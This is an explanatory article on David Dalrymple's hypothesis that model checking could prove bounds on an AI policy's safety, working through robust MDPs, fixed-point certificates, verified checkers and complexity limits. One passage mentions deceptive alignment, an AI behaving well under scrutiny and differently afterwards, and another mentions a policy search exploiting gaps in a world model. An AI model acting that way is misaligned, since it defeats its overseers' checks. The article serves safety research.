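# Can model checking prove bounds on what an AI system achieves? The feasibility hypothesis and the evidence

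## The hypothesis and the background it needs

In model checking, a computer proves that a mathematical model of a system has a stated property. Engineers have applied it to hardware and software since the 1980s. The Model-Checking Feasibility Hypothesis (feasibility hypothesis for short) is the claim that an algorithm could use this kind of proof to establish, before anyone uses a capable AI system, how well or how badly it will do on criteria people have written down. David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher who writes under the name davidad, proposed it in December 2022 in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, a draft plan for building very powerful AI without causing a catastrophe.

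### Testing and proof

People usually find out how an AI system behaves by testing it. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) describes two common forms of testing. In an "eval", testers put a fixed set of questions to a model, sample its answers and estimate how often they are unsafe. In red-teaming, skilled people try to provoke the worst output they can. Either can reveal a problem, but a clean result gives little information about the cases nobody tried. There are a great many of these, because users phrase requests in new ways and build models into larger programs that call them repeatedly.

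Suppose a manufacturer runs a robot vacuum cleaner along the top step of a staircase a thousand times and it never falls. If the true chance of a fall is 3 in 10,000 per pass, there is still about a 74% chance of seeing no falls in a thousand passes. And if every trial began with a full battery, the results provide no information about a fault that appears only when the battery is nearly flat.

A proof would start from a written description of the robot, the floor and the battery, and would set a limit on the chance of a fall for every battery level and starting position in that description. No proof can show whether the description fits the house.

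### What a model checker takes in and gives out

Edmund Clarke, Allen Emerson and Joseph Sifakis shared the 2007 Turing Award for developing model checking. In its basic form, the algorithm takes a property and a finite model, which describes the states a system can be in and the steps between them. The property is written in temporal logic, a notation for statements about time such as "the machine never crashes" or "every request eventually gets an answer". The algorithm checks every behaviour the model allows, and either confirms that the property holds or returns a counterexample, a sequence of steps that breaks it.

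AI systems act in uncertain surroundings, so the relevant branch is probabilistic model checking, which can output a number. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025), an overview of the field, traces it to the 1980s, when researchers devised algorithms to calculate the probability that a randomised program meets a temporal-logic specification. They later added costs and rewards, so an engineer can bound power consumption as well as the risk of failure.

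The standard model of an agent in a random environment, as *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021) explains, is the Markov decision process (MDP). *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2016) defines it by five items:

- a set *S* of states (for the vacuum cleaner, its position and battery level);
- an initial state *s*₀ (in the dock, fully charged);
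- a set *C* of choices, or actions, some of them available in each state (move forward, turn, go home);
- a function *Step* that gives, for each state and action, a probability for each next state (including the chance that a wheel slips);
- a labelling *L* that marks which statements are true in which states ("at the bottom of the stairs").

The next state depends only on the present state and the action. A policy is a rule that chooses an action in each state. In modern AI, it is often a neural network that developers train by reinforcement learning (RL), which is trial and error with a numerical reward. Once the policy is fixed, only chance remains, so the probability of a fall is a definite number that an algorithm can compute or bound. If the policy is not fixed, the algorithm can compute the lowest and highest probabilities that any policy could produce, written P<sub>min=?</sub>[ψ]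 and P<sub>max=?</sub>[ψ] for an event ψ. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) attributes the technique's appeal to its rigour, since the guarantee covers all possible events in the system, which here means the system as modelled.

In AI safety, a world model is a mathematical description of how the environment responds to actions. An MDP is a simple kind of world model. A desideratum is a formally stated feature of outcomes that people want to keep within limits, such as the robot staying off the stairs. The specification turns desiderata into a statement that can be proved, such as "the chance of a fall in a hundred passes is at most 3%". The bound is the limit that the algorithm proves. If the robot falls on 3 in 10,000 passes, the true chance of a fall in a hundred passes is 2.96%, so a proved upper bound of 2.97% would meet the specification. A proved bound of 20% would also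 be correct, but too loose to show that the specification is met. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes a family of safety proposals that combine a world model, a safety specification, and a verifier that supplies an auditable proof connecting the two.

### The claim of December 2022, clause by clause

Dalrymple's hypothesis is that it could become feasible to train RL policies so that a model-checking algorithm can prove high-confidence bounds on their performance against a world model and a list of safety desiderata. The algorithm would itself be formally verified and able to work with sets of probability distributions. Very capable AI would speed up the checking without being able to corrupt it. All this would happen early enough for the people who steer AI development to benefit from switching to this approach. A result can support one of these claims without supporting the others.

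**Policies trained to be checkable.** The claim concerns networks that developers would build to be checked, so failing to verify an existing language model does not refute it. Dalrymple's 2024 thesis lists ways to make a network easier to check. Developers could fine-tune it, prune it or distil it into a smaller one, and when the verifier finds situations in which the specification fails, they could add those to the training data. The 2022 design also keeps the top-level policy abstract to save computation, and delegates detailed perception to narrow, short-lived policies. The text does not establish that a network simple enough to check would still perform well enough to be worth using, and a policy can be very safe and very easy to verify because it does almost nothing.

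**Dalrymple wanted the checker itself to be proven correct**, because a bug in it could let a false proof through. The checker would use "symbolic" model checking, which handles large sets of states at once through formulas, without listing them. In *A list of core AI safety problems* (August 2023), he wrote that the chain of checkers verifying checkers ends quickly, because people can verify a verifier by hand in an interactive theorem prover such as Lean. Humans would understand the checker in detail, but would not need to understand the policy or the proof about it.

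**Bounds relative to a world model and desiderata.** The guarantee is a conditional one: if the world behaves as the model allows, the policy stays within the limits. The 2024 thesis gives the general shape,

for every *C* in *I*: P(unsafe trajectory | *C*) ≤ *p*,

where *I* is an infinite family of plausible starting conditions and a trajectory is the whole course of events that follows. An eval, by contrast, averages over a finite list of questions. The thesis also has a sample specification. It requires a probability below 1 in 10,000 that the AI's control harms someone who would have come to no harm had the AI done nothing. Specifications like this one concern events in the environment. Much existing work on neural networks proves something narrower, about how a network's outputs relate to its inputs, and Dalrymple notes that this can capture resistance to manipulated inputs but no physical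 kind of safety.

**Uncertainty as a credal set.** A credal set is a convex set of probability distributions, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. If someone knows only that the chance of a fall on each pass lies between 1 and 3 in 10,000, the set includes every probability in that range. A policy meets the bound only if it does so for every distribution in the set. Over a hundred passes, the chance of a fall ranges from about 1% to 2.96%, so the bound must hold at 2.96%.

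Dalrymple used the term "infra-Bayesian", which belongs to a more ambitious theory, but he explains in a footnote to his 2022 text that he mostly meant credal sets. A reader who summarised the idea in the comments thought that it depended heavily on the choice of set. The set has to be wide enough to include some model in which a harmful plan shows up as harmful, but narrow enough that sensible policies still pass, since no policy would pass if the set included every freak event that physics permits. The reader argued that if such sets exist, a minimal toy example should too, and reported that Dalrymple agreed.

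**AI can affect how long a proof takes without affecting whether it is correct.** Branch and bound, one of the algorithms Dalrymple had in mind, is an example. To prove a limit for every position on the floor, the algorithm first tries to bound the whole floor at once. If the result is too loose, it splits the floor and bounds each part, splitting again wherever a bound is still too loose. Depending on how the splits are chosen, the algorithm may finish in minutes or never finish. But it accepts a region only when it has a valid bound for that region, so even a malicious choice cannot produce a false proof. An untrusted AI system could therefore choose the splits.

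This protection covers only the checker. The same commenter pointed out that an AI able to find a suitable policy is "putting adversarial pressure on your theorem". If the world model or the desiderata have a gap, a strong search may find a policy that satisfies the theorem by exploiting it.

**Soon enough to matter.** The last clause requires a "strong Pareto improvement" for an "implementation-adequate coalition". The coalition is roughly a weighted majority of the decision-makers who matter in AI, and the change must leave each member better off. Even if all the mathematics worked, a method would fail this clause if it arrived after dangerous systems did, or if it were so expensive that developers preferred to carry on as before. The 2022 text gives no date. Dalrymple's 2024 thesis gives rough numbers for his most ambitious scenario: under 15 years to reach the goal, with more than 5%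 of the economic value of unconstrained AI along the way.

### The restatement of April 2023

Few readers could follow the original, so Gabin Kolly and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie wrote a longer explanation, *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, based on conversations with Dalrymple, who proofread it. In their version, the hypothesis is that people should be able to prove bounds on the values an AI will achieve for the desiderata. This definition is looser than the original because it omits the verified checker and the deadline, though both appear elsewhere in the plan.

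They also wrote that checking would have to be mostly automatic because the task was so large. They said that branch and bound had increased the size of the neural networks that could be verified from about a hundred neurons in 2017 to a million in 2022. They added that model checking for RL agents worked only in simple environments, and they did not know whether it could scale up within a few years.

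The second claim can be tested using verification competitions, but it supports the hypothesis less than it seems to, because a neuron count measures only the network. To verify an RL agent, the checker must follow the network and its environment together, step after step, while each changes what the other does next. A thousandfold or even ten-thousandfold gain on the network alone does not carry over to that problem, which is presumably why the two authors could report the gain and still be unsure about RL.

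They were more concrete about automation. Their proposed experiment starts from Storm or PRISM, two existing probabilistic model checkers, or from the logic solver Z3. Researchers would record the decisions that the tool's hand-written heuristics make on many problems, fine-tune a language model to imitate them, replace the heuristics with the model, and then train it further with a reward for each problem solved. They knew of no one who had run a simulation of any size with infra-Bayesian uncertainty.

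A commenter on *A list of core AI safety problems* took the point about environments further, doubting that the checking was feasible even in principle. Tools of the kind Kolly and Segerie cited first build a Markov chain by querying the network state by state, and a realistic world model has far too many states for that. Lumping states together ("coarse-graining") reduces the number but loses precision. Dalrymple accepted most of this, including the trade-off between computing time and the tightness of the bound. But he held that an algorithm can obtain a sound bound in finite time even for a model with a continuum of states, and that nobody would deploy a policy whose bound was too loose to justify confidence. He also wrote that he did not expect existing model-checking methods to scale well, and that the search for proofs would need powerful AI heuristics. The hypothesis therefore depends,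 by his own account, on automation that did not yet exist. He gave the whole plan about a 30% chance of working in time.

### What the companion hypotheses cover

The 2022 plan rests on three other hypotheses, and much of what people hope for from "provably safe AI" belongs to them.

The scientific sufficiency hypothesis is that people could train a world model accurate enough for the plan's purposes and still understand it as well as they understand existing science. The deontic sufficiency hypothesis is that there is a set of outcome features that humans can understand and that make existential safety very likely if all are kept near zero. Kolly and Segerie compare this to the rule that sound below 80 decibels is safe for the ears, which anyone can apply without understanding music. The time-bounded optimisation thesis is that RL tasks can have time limits that keep capable agents from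 locking in the future, for example through a reward that turns negative if the agent doesn't shut down on schedule.

The feasibility hypothesis could be true while all three are false. People would then have valid proofs about a wrong model, or about the wrong desiderata. Dalrymple expected that if any of the hypotheses failed, the failure could be detected before deployment, and the plan would flop without causing a catastrophe. This is easy to believe for the feasibility hypothesis, since a missing proof is hard to overlook. It is much less obvious for the world model, because a proof looks the same whether its premises are true or false.

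### Why Dalrymple wanted proofs

AI safety researchers have many accounts of how a system that did well in training might go wrong later. It may have learned a goal that matched the intended one only on the training cases ("goal misgeneralisation"), or it may behave well while it expects scrutiny and differently afterwards ("deceptive alignment"). Each account suggests its own tests and remedies. In questions and answers he posted beneath the 2022 text, Dalrymple described such inner failures as stories about why bad behaviour might occur in unfamiliar situations, and wrote that the behaviour is what is actually bad. A proof over all inputs in the model rules out the behaviour whatever its cause, including causes nobody has thought of yet.

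He saw a similar advantage over interpretability, the attempt to understand a network by studying its internal workings. A useful network will always be too large for anyone to understand fully, and people end up examining the parts they can make sense of, while a model checker works with the entire network. In *A list of core AI safety problems* he conceded that nobody will know enough about the world to prove that no unlucky coincidence ever leads to disaster, so he asked for bounds on probabilities rather than certainty.

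### From the 2022 text to the evidence

In March 2024 Dalrymple added a note that the 2022 draft was "largely outdated" by his thesis for a programme at ARIA, a British research funding agency. The thesis keeps the draft's central bet on networks trained for verifiability, AI systems that search for proofs, and a formally verified program that checks them. But it replaces the single model-checking algorithm with many kinds of certificate, mathematical objects that are hard to find and easy to check. Ammann's successor thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), likewise leaves the search to AI and keeps the checker small and trusted. Any sound bound on a policy's behaviour should therefore count as evidence, even if it wasn't produced by model checking in the textbook sense.

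That leaves four questions, and progress on one can leave another where it was:

- **Size of network.** How large a neural network can a sound method handle, and is a network of that size capable enough to be useful?
- **Richness of environment.** Can the method follow a policy and its surroundings together over time, when the surroundings are continuous, random and only partly known?
- **Automation.** Can AI systems find the proofs, so that people need to read only the world model, the specification and the checker?
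- **Time.** Can all of this become cheap enough, early enough, for developers to choose it over the systems they would otherwise deploy?

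## How a bound is proved, with a worked example

A cleaning robot follows a fixed policy. It works until the job is done, and it drives to its charger whenever the battery runs low. Four states are enough to model it: Working, Low battery, Finished and Crashed. From Working, the robot can finish the job, run low on battery or crash. From Low battery, it can get back to work or crash on the way to the charger. Finished and Crashed are final. The engineers do not know the exact probability of each transition, but they can give a range for it.

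| From | To | Lowest probability | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | Finished | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Working | Low battery | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Working | Crashed | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Low battery | Working | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Low battery | Crashed | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The specification is that the robot, starting in Working, crashes with a probability of at most 5%. The table doesn't show the probability of a crash directly, because the robot may go back and forth between Working and Low battery any number of times before a run ends.

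### The equations for a fixed policy

The *reachability probability* is the chance that a run ever enters a set of target states, here Crashed. The *expected total reward* is the average, over all runs, of the total rewards or costs collected on the way to the target, such as minutes or units of energy. Tools reduce more complicated temporal-logic properties to reachability. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* explains that they translate a property's formula into an automaton that tracks a run's progress towards satisfying it, combine the automaton with the model, and analyse the combination.

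Suppose first that every probability has a single known value. Let *π*(*s*) be the action that the policy takes in state *s*, *P*(*s*, *π*(*s*), *s′*) the probability that *s′* comes next, and *x*(*s*) the chance of ever reaching the target from *s*. Then

*x*(*s*) = Σ<sub>*s′*</sub> *P*(*s*, *π*(*s*), *s′*) · *x*(*s′*),

with *x*(*s*) = 1 in the target and *x*(*s*) = 0 wherever no path leads to the target. This is a Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. The chance of a crash from one state is the average of the chances from the states that may come next, weighted by how likely each is. For the expected total reward *v*(*s*), the reward *R* for the current step comes on top:

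*v*(*s*) = *R*(*s*, *π*(*s*)) + Σ<sub>*s′*</sub> *P*(*s*, *π*(*s*), *s′*) · *v*(*s′*),

with *v*(*s*) = 0 in the target. There is one equation per state. If nobody has fixed the policy, the right-hand side gets a maximum or minimum over the available actions.

### An adversary inside the ranges

A robust MDP has a set of possible transition probabilities where an ordinary MDP has one value. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a game between the agent, which chooses actions, and an adversary called "nature", which chooses the probabilities from the set. In an interval MDP, each transition probability has a lower and an upper limit, and the probabilities of an action's outcomes must add up to one. For each state and action, the distributions that meet these conditions form a credal set, which is a convex set of probability distributions.

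For a fixed policy and an outcome that people want to avoid, the robust Bellman equation is

*x*(*s*) = max<sub>*p* ∈ 𝒫(*s*, *π*(*s*))</sub> Σ<sub>*s′*</sub> *p*(*s′*) · *x*(*s′*),

where 𝒫(*s*, *π*(*s*)) is the set of allowed distributions. For an outcome that people want, the maximum becomes a minimum.

Finding the maximum is easy for intervals. Give every outcome its lowest probability, then hand out the remainder, worst outcome first. From Working, the lowest values add up to 0.94, which leaves 0.06. Crashing is the worst outcome and takes 0.02 of this, which brings it to its limit of 0.03. Running low on battery is the next worst and takes the other 0.04, reaching 0.12. Finishing stays at 0.85. From Low battery, the same procedure gives 0.10 for a crash and 0.90 for a return to work. With *x* for the chance of a crash from Working and *y* for the chance from Low battery, the worst case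 is

*x* = 0.03 + 0.12*y*
*y* = 0.10 + 0.90*x*.

Putting the second equation into the first gives *x* = 0.042 + 0.108*x*, so *x* = 0.042/0.892, or about 4.7%, and *y* is about 14.2%. The robot narrowly meets the specification.

For the best case, the remainder goes to the least bad outcomes first. Adding 0.05 to the chance of finishing brings it to its limit of 0.90. The last 0.01 goes to a low battery, which is better than a crash, and raises its chance from the minimum of 0.08 to 0.09. The equations are then *x* = 0.01 + 0.09*y* and *y* = 0.05 + 0.95*x*, so *x* is about 1.6%. Every world that fits the table has a crash probability between 1.6% and 4.7%.

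Expected rewards are bounded the same way, but the worst-case probabilities may differ. Suppose a stint of work takes 10 minutes, a trip to the charger takes 60, and the clock stops when the robot finishes or crashes. The longest average run, *v*, solves *v* = 10 + 0.12*w* and *w* = 60 + 0.95*v*, where *w* is the average from Low battery, and comes to about 19.4 minutes. In this worst case, the robot returns to work from Low battery with probability 0.95, because a crash would stop the clock. In the crash calculation, that probability was 0.90. Both bounds hold at once, but no single set of probabilities reaches both, so a total score that adds up separate worst cases is more pessimistic than it needs to be. If the clock stopped only at Finished, the longest average run would be infinite, because a run that crashes never reaches Finished and the usual convention counts such a run as infinitely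 long.

These calculations let the probabilities in each state vary independently of those in other states, a condition called rectangularity. A wet floor would probably raise the risk of a crash in both states by linked amounts. The interval model ignores that link and so includes some combinations of probabilities that cannot occur. The bound is still sound but may be looser than necessary. Rectangularity keeps the calculation tractable, whereas evaluating a policy with arbitrary links between states is NP-hard. Suilen and colleagues also report that, under rectangularity, the worst-case value is the same whether the probabilities stay fixed or may change at every visit to a state. The 4.7% therefore applies whether the robot's true crash rate is fixed but unknown or drifts within the range.

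Intervals are only one way to define the uncertainty set. An *L*₁-MDP limits how far the whole distribution may lie from a reference distribution. A multi-environment MDP lists a finite number of complete candidate environments, one of which is the true one. This is closer to how scientists think about rival theories, but the resulting set is not rectangular, so the best policy may need memory and randomness.

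### A certificate for the 5% bound

Solving the equations gives the number, but a reader of the number has to trust whoever solved them. Suppose instead that an untrusted program proposes the pair (0.05, 0.15), claiming that the chance of a crash is at most 5% from Working and at most 15% from Low battery. A checker puts the pair into the right-hand sides of the worst-case equations:

0.03 + 0.12 × 0.15 = 0.048 ≤ 0.05
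0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.145 ≤ 0.15.

Neither result exceeds the proposed number, which proves the 5% bound. If the program had proposed (0.04, 0.15), the first line would have given 0.048, which is more than 0.04, so the checker would have rejected the pair. As with the choice of splits in branch and bound, a bad proposal wastes time but cannot make the checker accept a false bound.

*Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) gives this kind of certificate for all finite MDPs. Its condition for an upper bound is *B*(*x*) ≤ *x* in every state, where *B* computes all the right-hand sides at once. The condition applies to the robot because the policy is fixed, which leaves nature as the only player, and nature's choices serve as the MDP's actions. If the policy were not fixed, the model would be a two-player game, which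 Chatterjee and colleagues leave to future work.

Induction on the number of steps shows that the inequalities suffice. The chance of crashing within zero steps is 0 from both states, so the proposal is at least as high. Suppose the proposal is at least as high as the chance of crashing within *n* steps. Applying *B* to the *n*-step chances gives the chances for *n* + 1 steps. *B* only multiplies its inputs by probabilities, adds them up and takes a maximum, so higher inputs never produce lower outputs. The chances for *n* + 1 steps are therefore no higher than *B* of the proposal, which the checker has found to be no higher than the proposal. For the robot starting in Working, the worst-case chance of a crash is 3% within one step, 4.2% within two and about 4.5% within three, and it can never pass 5%. The chance of ever crashing is the limit of this sequence, so it cannot pass 5% either.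 Chatterjee and colleagues derive the same result from the Knaster–Tarski theorem, a general statement about order-preserving operations.

The checker sometimes rejects a true claim. Both numbers in (0.05, 0.20) are correct upper bounds, but the pair fails because the first line gives 0.054, which is above 0.05. The proposed numbers must be consistent with each other as well as true. This makes certificates harder to find, but a complete search won't miss a true bound, because the exact solution always passes.

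### Lower bounds need something more

Showing that the robot is useful requires a lower bound on its chance of finishing, because an upper bound on crashes is no evidence of usefulness. For a lower bound, the inequalities are reversed. The pair (0.95, 0.85) satisfies them, because 0.85 + 0.12 × 0.85 = 0.952 is at least 0.95, and 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855 is at least 0.85.

Inequalities alone would allow false lower bounds. If the example had a fifth state in which the robot sits idle forever, that state's equation would be *x* = *x*, which every number satisfies, so a program could "prove" that an idle robot finishes with certainty. Chatterjee and colleagues prevent this with a ranking function, which gives each state a number that limits its distance from the target. The checker accepts a positive lower bound only for a state with a finite rank. In the example, Finished gets rank 0, Working 1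 and Low battery 2. The idle state's rank must be infinite, because a finite rank would have to be larger than itself, so the checker rejects the false claim.

*Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and colleagues, 2025) extends checkable certificates to several properties at once, including properties of behaviour that never ends. Such certificates are needed when one policy has to satisfy every item on a list of desiderata.

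### How tools find the numbers, and how they can go wrong

The most common method in probabilistic model checkers is value iteration. It starts with 1 in the target and 0 everywhere else, then repeatedly applies the right-hand sides of the Bellman equations. For the robot, this gives the same sequence as before: 3%, 4.2%, about 4.5%, and so on towards 4.7%. The numbers approach the answer from below, and the program needs a stopping rule. Traditionally, it stopped when a round changed the numbers by less than a small threshold, such as one in a million.

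This rule can fail badly. Suppose another robot, in each second, crashes with probability 1 in 10 million, finishes with the same probability, and otherwise waits. It is equally likely to end up crashed or finished, so its crash probability is 50%. After one round, value iteration's estimate has risen from 0 to only 0.0000001. The change is below the threshold, so the program stops and reports practically no risk. Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025), in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, note that the error can be arbitrarily large whatever threshold the user picks. According to *Correct Approximation of Stationary Distributions* (2023), nobody had a sound stopping rule for reachability until a few years earlier, and every model checker used a best-effort rule without any guarantee. Model checkers could therefore report wrong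 probabilities for most of the field's history.

Interval iteration fixes the problem by running a second sequence from above, which starts at 1 everywhere except in states where the answer is certainly 0. The true value always lies between the two sequences, and the program stops when they are close enough. The bounds on the first robot's worst-case chance of a crash, starting from Working, change as follows.

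| Rounds | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | 3.00% | 15.00% |
| 2 | 4.20% | 15.00% |
| 3 | 4.52% | 5.82% |
| 5 | 4.68% | 4.83% |
| 7 | 4.70% | 4.73% |

After five rounds the upper bound is below 5%, which proves the specification. For the waiting robot, interval iteration would need about 69 million rounds to bring the bounds within one in a million of each other. If the user stops it early, the interval still contains the true value but is too wide to be useful.

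The upper sequence can get stuck when the system can cycle among some states forever, because if those states all have the value 1, they keep it in every round. Interval iteration therefore starts by merging such groups of states. Rounding can also make a bound wrong, so the table rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up. The lower bound after seven rounds is 4.706%, and ordinary rounding to 4.71% would have put it above the true value of 4.7085%. Computers apply ordinary rounding at about the sixteenth digit, so sound tools switch the processor to directed rounding, which rounds each bound away from the true value.

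*Sound Value Iteration* (Quatmann and Katoen, 2018) presents another sound method, which performed well enough on a large set of benchmarks to be a reasonable alternative. Optimistic value iteration, also sound, first runs ordinary value iteration, then sets a candidate upper bound slightly above the result and checks it with the certificate inequality. *The revised practitioner's guide to MDP model checking algorithms* (Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues, 2026) compares the main algorithms on three benchmark sets and finds value iteration, including this optimistic form, a sensible default, though other methods do better on some models. In any of these methods, a learned heuristic could choose which states to update next, and poor choices would only make the bounds take longer to meet.

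### PRISM and Storm

In PRISM and Storm, an engineer usually describes the model as a short program, with variables such as a battery level and rules for how they change. The tool generates all reachable states, solves the Bellman equations, and returns either a number or a yes-or-no answer. On request, it also returns the policy that achieves the number.

*Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this on Orchard, a children's board game. The players roll a die and try to pick sixteen pieces of fruit before a raven has taken five steps. The model has 22,469 states, and Storm computes in a fraction of a second that the best strategy wins with a probability of 63.1%. Storm can also fix a policy and check it against another property. The strategy that is best for winning collects all the cherries with a probability of 77.3%, while a strategy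 aimed at collecting them does so with a probability of 91.2%.

The same tutorial turns the game into an interval MDP by letting the chance of each face of the die vary by 1/36, or 2.8 percentage points, in either direction. The guaranteed chance of winning drops from 63.1% to 43.2%, while the chance with the most favourable die is 79.6%. Volk and colleagues remark that the die now matters much more than the strategy. A game lasts more than twenty rounds on average, so small uncertainties add up, as they will for any policy that acts many times.

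Both tools have ways to avoid writing out every state. Storm can store the 44,954 transitions of Orchard in a decision diagram (a compressed graph) with 946 nodes. It can also merge states that behave identically, which shrinks this model by 95%. These savings depend on regularity in the model, and Orchard is a very regular board game because its four kinds of fruit are interchangeable.

Interval MDPs are also the usual way to handle continuous environments. *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (2026) uses them as finite stand-ins for systems with a continuum of states and solves them with robust value iteration, which PRISM and Storm both implement.

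### Who checks the model checker?

The 2022 hypothesis requires a checker that is itself proven correct. Ordinary model checkers rely on paper proofs and hand-written code, which leaves room for errors. Kohlen and colleagues report that the published pseudocode for sound value iteration has a subtle omission, which shows up on only one of 78 benchmark models. They also found that mcsta, another established model checker, runs forever on some inputs when it applies interval iteration to expected rewards.

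Two projects published in 2025 address the problem in different ways. In one, Kohlen and colleagues verified the solver. They proved interval iteration correct in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant in which a small kernel checks every step. They then refined the abstract algorithm, with a proof at each stage, into low-level code that uses ordinary floating-point numbers with directed rounding. They proved that the two arrays this code returns are lower and upper bounds. Their proof that the bounds meet covers only exact arithmetic, though the bounds always met in the experiments. The team built the code into mcsta, where it ran about as fast as the unverified versions.

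Chatterjee and colleagues also used Isabelle/HOL, but they verified a certificate checker rather than the solver. They changed Storm so that it produces certificates, which the checker examines in exact arithmetic. Ordinary interval iteration produced many invalid certificates because of rounding errors, so the team had to adjust the algorithm to get valid ones. The certificates also exposed bugs in the team's own new code. This second design is the one that suits the feasibility hypothesis, because it does not matter what produced the certificate.

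In both projects, unverified code reads the engineer's description and builds the list of states. Kohlen and colleagues also use unverified code to merge the circling states and convert probabilities into floating-point numbers. A bug in any of these steps could produce a correct proof about the wrong model. Dalrymple also wanted a symbolic checker that can handle credal sets, but the verified solver takes exact probabilities and an explicit list of states. Chatterjee and colleagues name symbolic methods as future work. An engineer can encode the intervals for a fixed policy by listing nature's extreme choices as actions, but the list grows quickly when a state has many possible successors. The verified checker that the hypothesis describes is partly built, and the missing parts look like laborious but ordinary engineering.

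### How large a model the tools can handle

Kohlen and colleagues ran their verified solver on 49 benchmark problems with between 1 million and 100 million states, using a desktop processor and 128 gigabytes of memory. None reached the ten-minute time limit. The measured times cover only the iteration, and generating the states takes additional time.

Certificates take more computing resources. Chatterjee and colleagues tried 447 problems, with a limit of 15 minutes and 16 gigabytes for each, and obtained valid certificates for 396. Storm usually produced the certificate within a minute for models of up to about 100,000 states, and usually ran out of time above 10 million. The verified checker needed a few seconds for models of up to 100,000 states and usually less than 30 seconds for a million, and much of that time went into reading the file.

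Just 27 yes-or-no variables produce more than a hundred million states, an example of state explosion. A household robot's surroundings have far more than 27 features that matter. The size of the policy is much less of a problem here, since the tool only has to run the network once per state.

Faster computers and better search will not remove this limit, because these certificates contain at least one number for every state. Even an AI prover that guessed the right numbers immediately would still have to write them all down, and the checker would have to read them. Kohlen and colleagues make a related point about their own field, that a checker that takes the entire model as input may face a fundamental limit on its speed. For rich environments, the certificate has to be shorter than a list, such as a formula or a small neural network that gives the bound for any state. The checker then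 has to verify the inequality over whole regions of states at once.

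## Theory: what is hard or impossible to prove

An algorithm can compute a reachability probability in an MDP in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of states. But engineers describe a model by its variables, and *n* yes-or-no variables give 2<sup>*n*</sup> states. The table assumes a computer that stores eight bytes per state and updates a billion states per second.

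| Yes-or-no variables | States | Memory | Time for one round of value iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 130 million | 1 gigabyte | 0.1 seconds |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 9 terabytes | 18 minutes |
| 60 | 1.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 9 million terabytes | 37 years |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup> | 10<sup>19</sup> terabytes | 40 trillion years |

A computer with twice the memory and twice the speed has room for one more variable.

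Tools can sometimes avoid going through the states one by one, as Storm does when it compresses the Orchard game, but no method can do this for every model. Michael Littman proved in 1997 that, for an MDP described by variables and rules, deciding whether some policy reaches a goal with at least a given probability is EXPTIME-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time, which provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. Fixing the policy doesn't help if the transition probabilities come from a credal set, because nature's choices then replace the agent's. So in the worst case, computing the robust bounds in the feasibility hypothesis is as hard as finding the best policy.

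### Verifying a neural network

A network adds its own difficulties. Many networks consist of ReLU neurons, which output their weighted input if it is positive and zero otherwise. In the 2017 paper that introduced the verification tool Reluplex, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that, together with its output, meets a given set of linear conditions. The conditions describe a violation, such as "the stairs are within ten centimetres and the network chooses *forward*".

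A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that is quick to check. Here, that proof is the offending input. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP translates into it. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-complete problem, and most theorists think none exists.

The translation starts from 3-SAT, the standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "*a* or *b* or not *c*", and a solution sets each variable to true (1) or false (0) so that every clause holds. A network can compute that clause as 1 − ReLU(*c* − *a* − *b*), which is 0 when *a* and *b* are false and *c* is true, and 1 for the other seven combinations. The network's inputs can take any value from 0 to 1, so for each input *x* it also outputs *x* − ReLU(2*x* − 1), which is 0 only if *x* is exactly 0 or 1. The formula has a solution exactly when some input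 makes every clause output 1 and every extra output 0, so an algorithm that verified all ReLU networks quickly would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

A slow method always works, though. Each neuron is either on or off, and fixing the on-off pattern makes the network linear, so linear programming can settle each pattern. A network with 300 neurons has up to 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> patterns, but branch and bound often needs to examine only a tiny fraction of them.

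A bad input is a short proof that a network is unsafe. Because deciding whether a bad input exists is NP-complete, some safe networks probably have only extremely long proofs of safety. If every safe network had a proof of polynomial length, NP would equal coNP, which most theorists doubt. An AI system can speed up the search for a proof, but it cannot find a short one if none exists.

Probabilities make the problem even harder. If each input of the 3-SAT network is a fair coin toss, the probability that all clauses hold is the number of solutions divided by 2<sup>*n*</sup>. Computing it exactly means counting solutions, which is #P-hard. Seinosuke Toda showed in 1991 that a fast counting algorithm would give fast algorithms for the whole polynomial hierarchy, a series of problem classes that extends NP. The hypothesis requires only bounds, which can be easier to compute, but finding a bound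 tight enough to distinguish zero solutions from one is at least as hard as solving 3-SAT.

### Questions that no algorithm can settle

A yes-or-no problem is undecidable if no algorithm, even with unlimited time, can answer every instance correctly. Under Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, any property of what a program computes is undecidable if some programs have it and others lack it.

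*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) considers a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI assistant and must back each verdict with evidence that a machine can check. Suppose a program searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden operation if it finds one. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, and nobody has proved the conjecture. More generally, a program can run any computation and perform the forbidden operation only if the computation finishes. A gatekeeper that could certify every safe program of this kind could also recognise every computation that never ends, which Alan Turing's work on the halting problem shows is impossible. Unsafe programs are easier to identify, because running one for long enough will reveal the forbidden operation.

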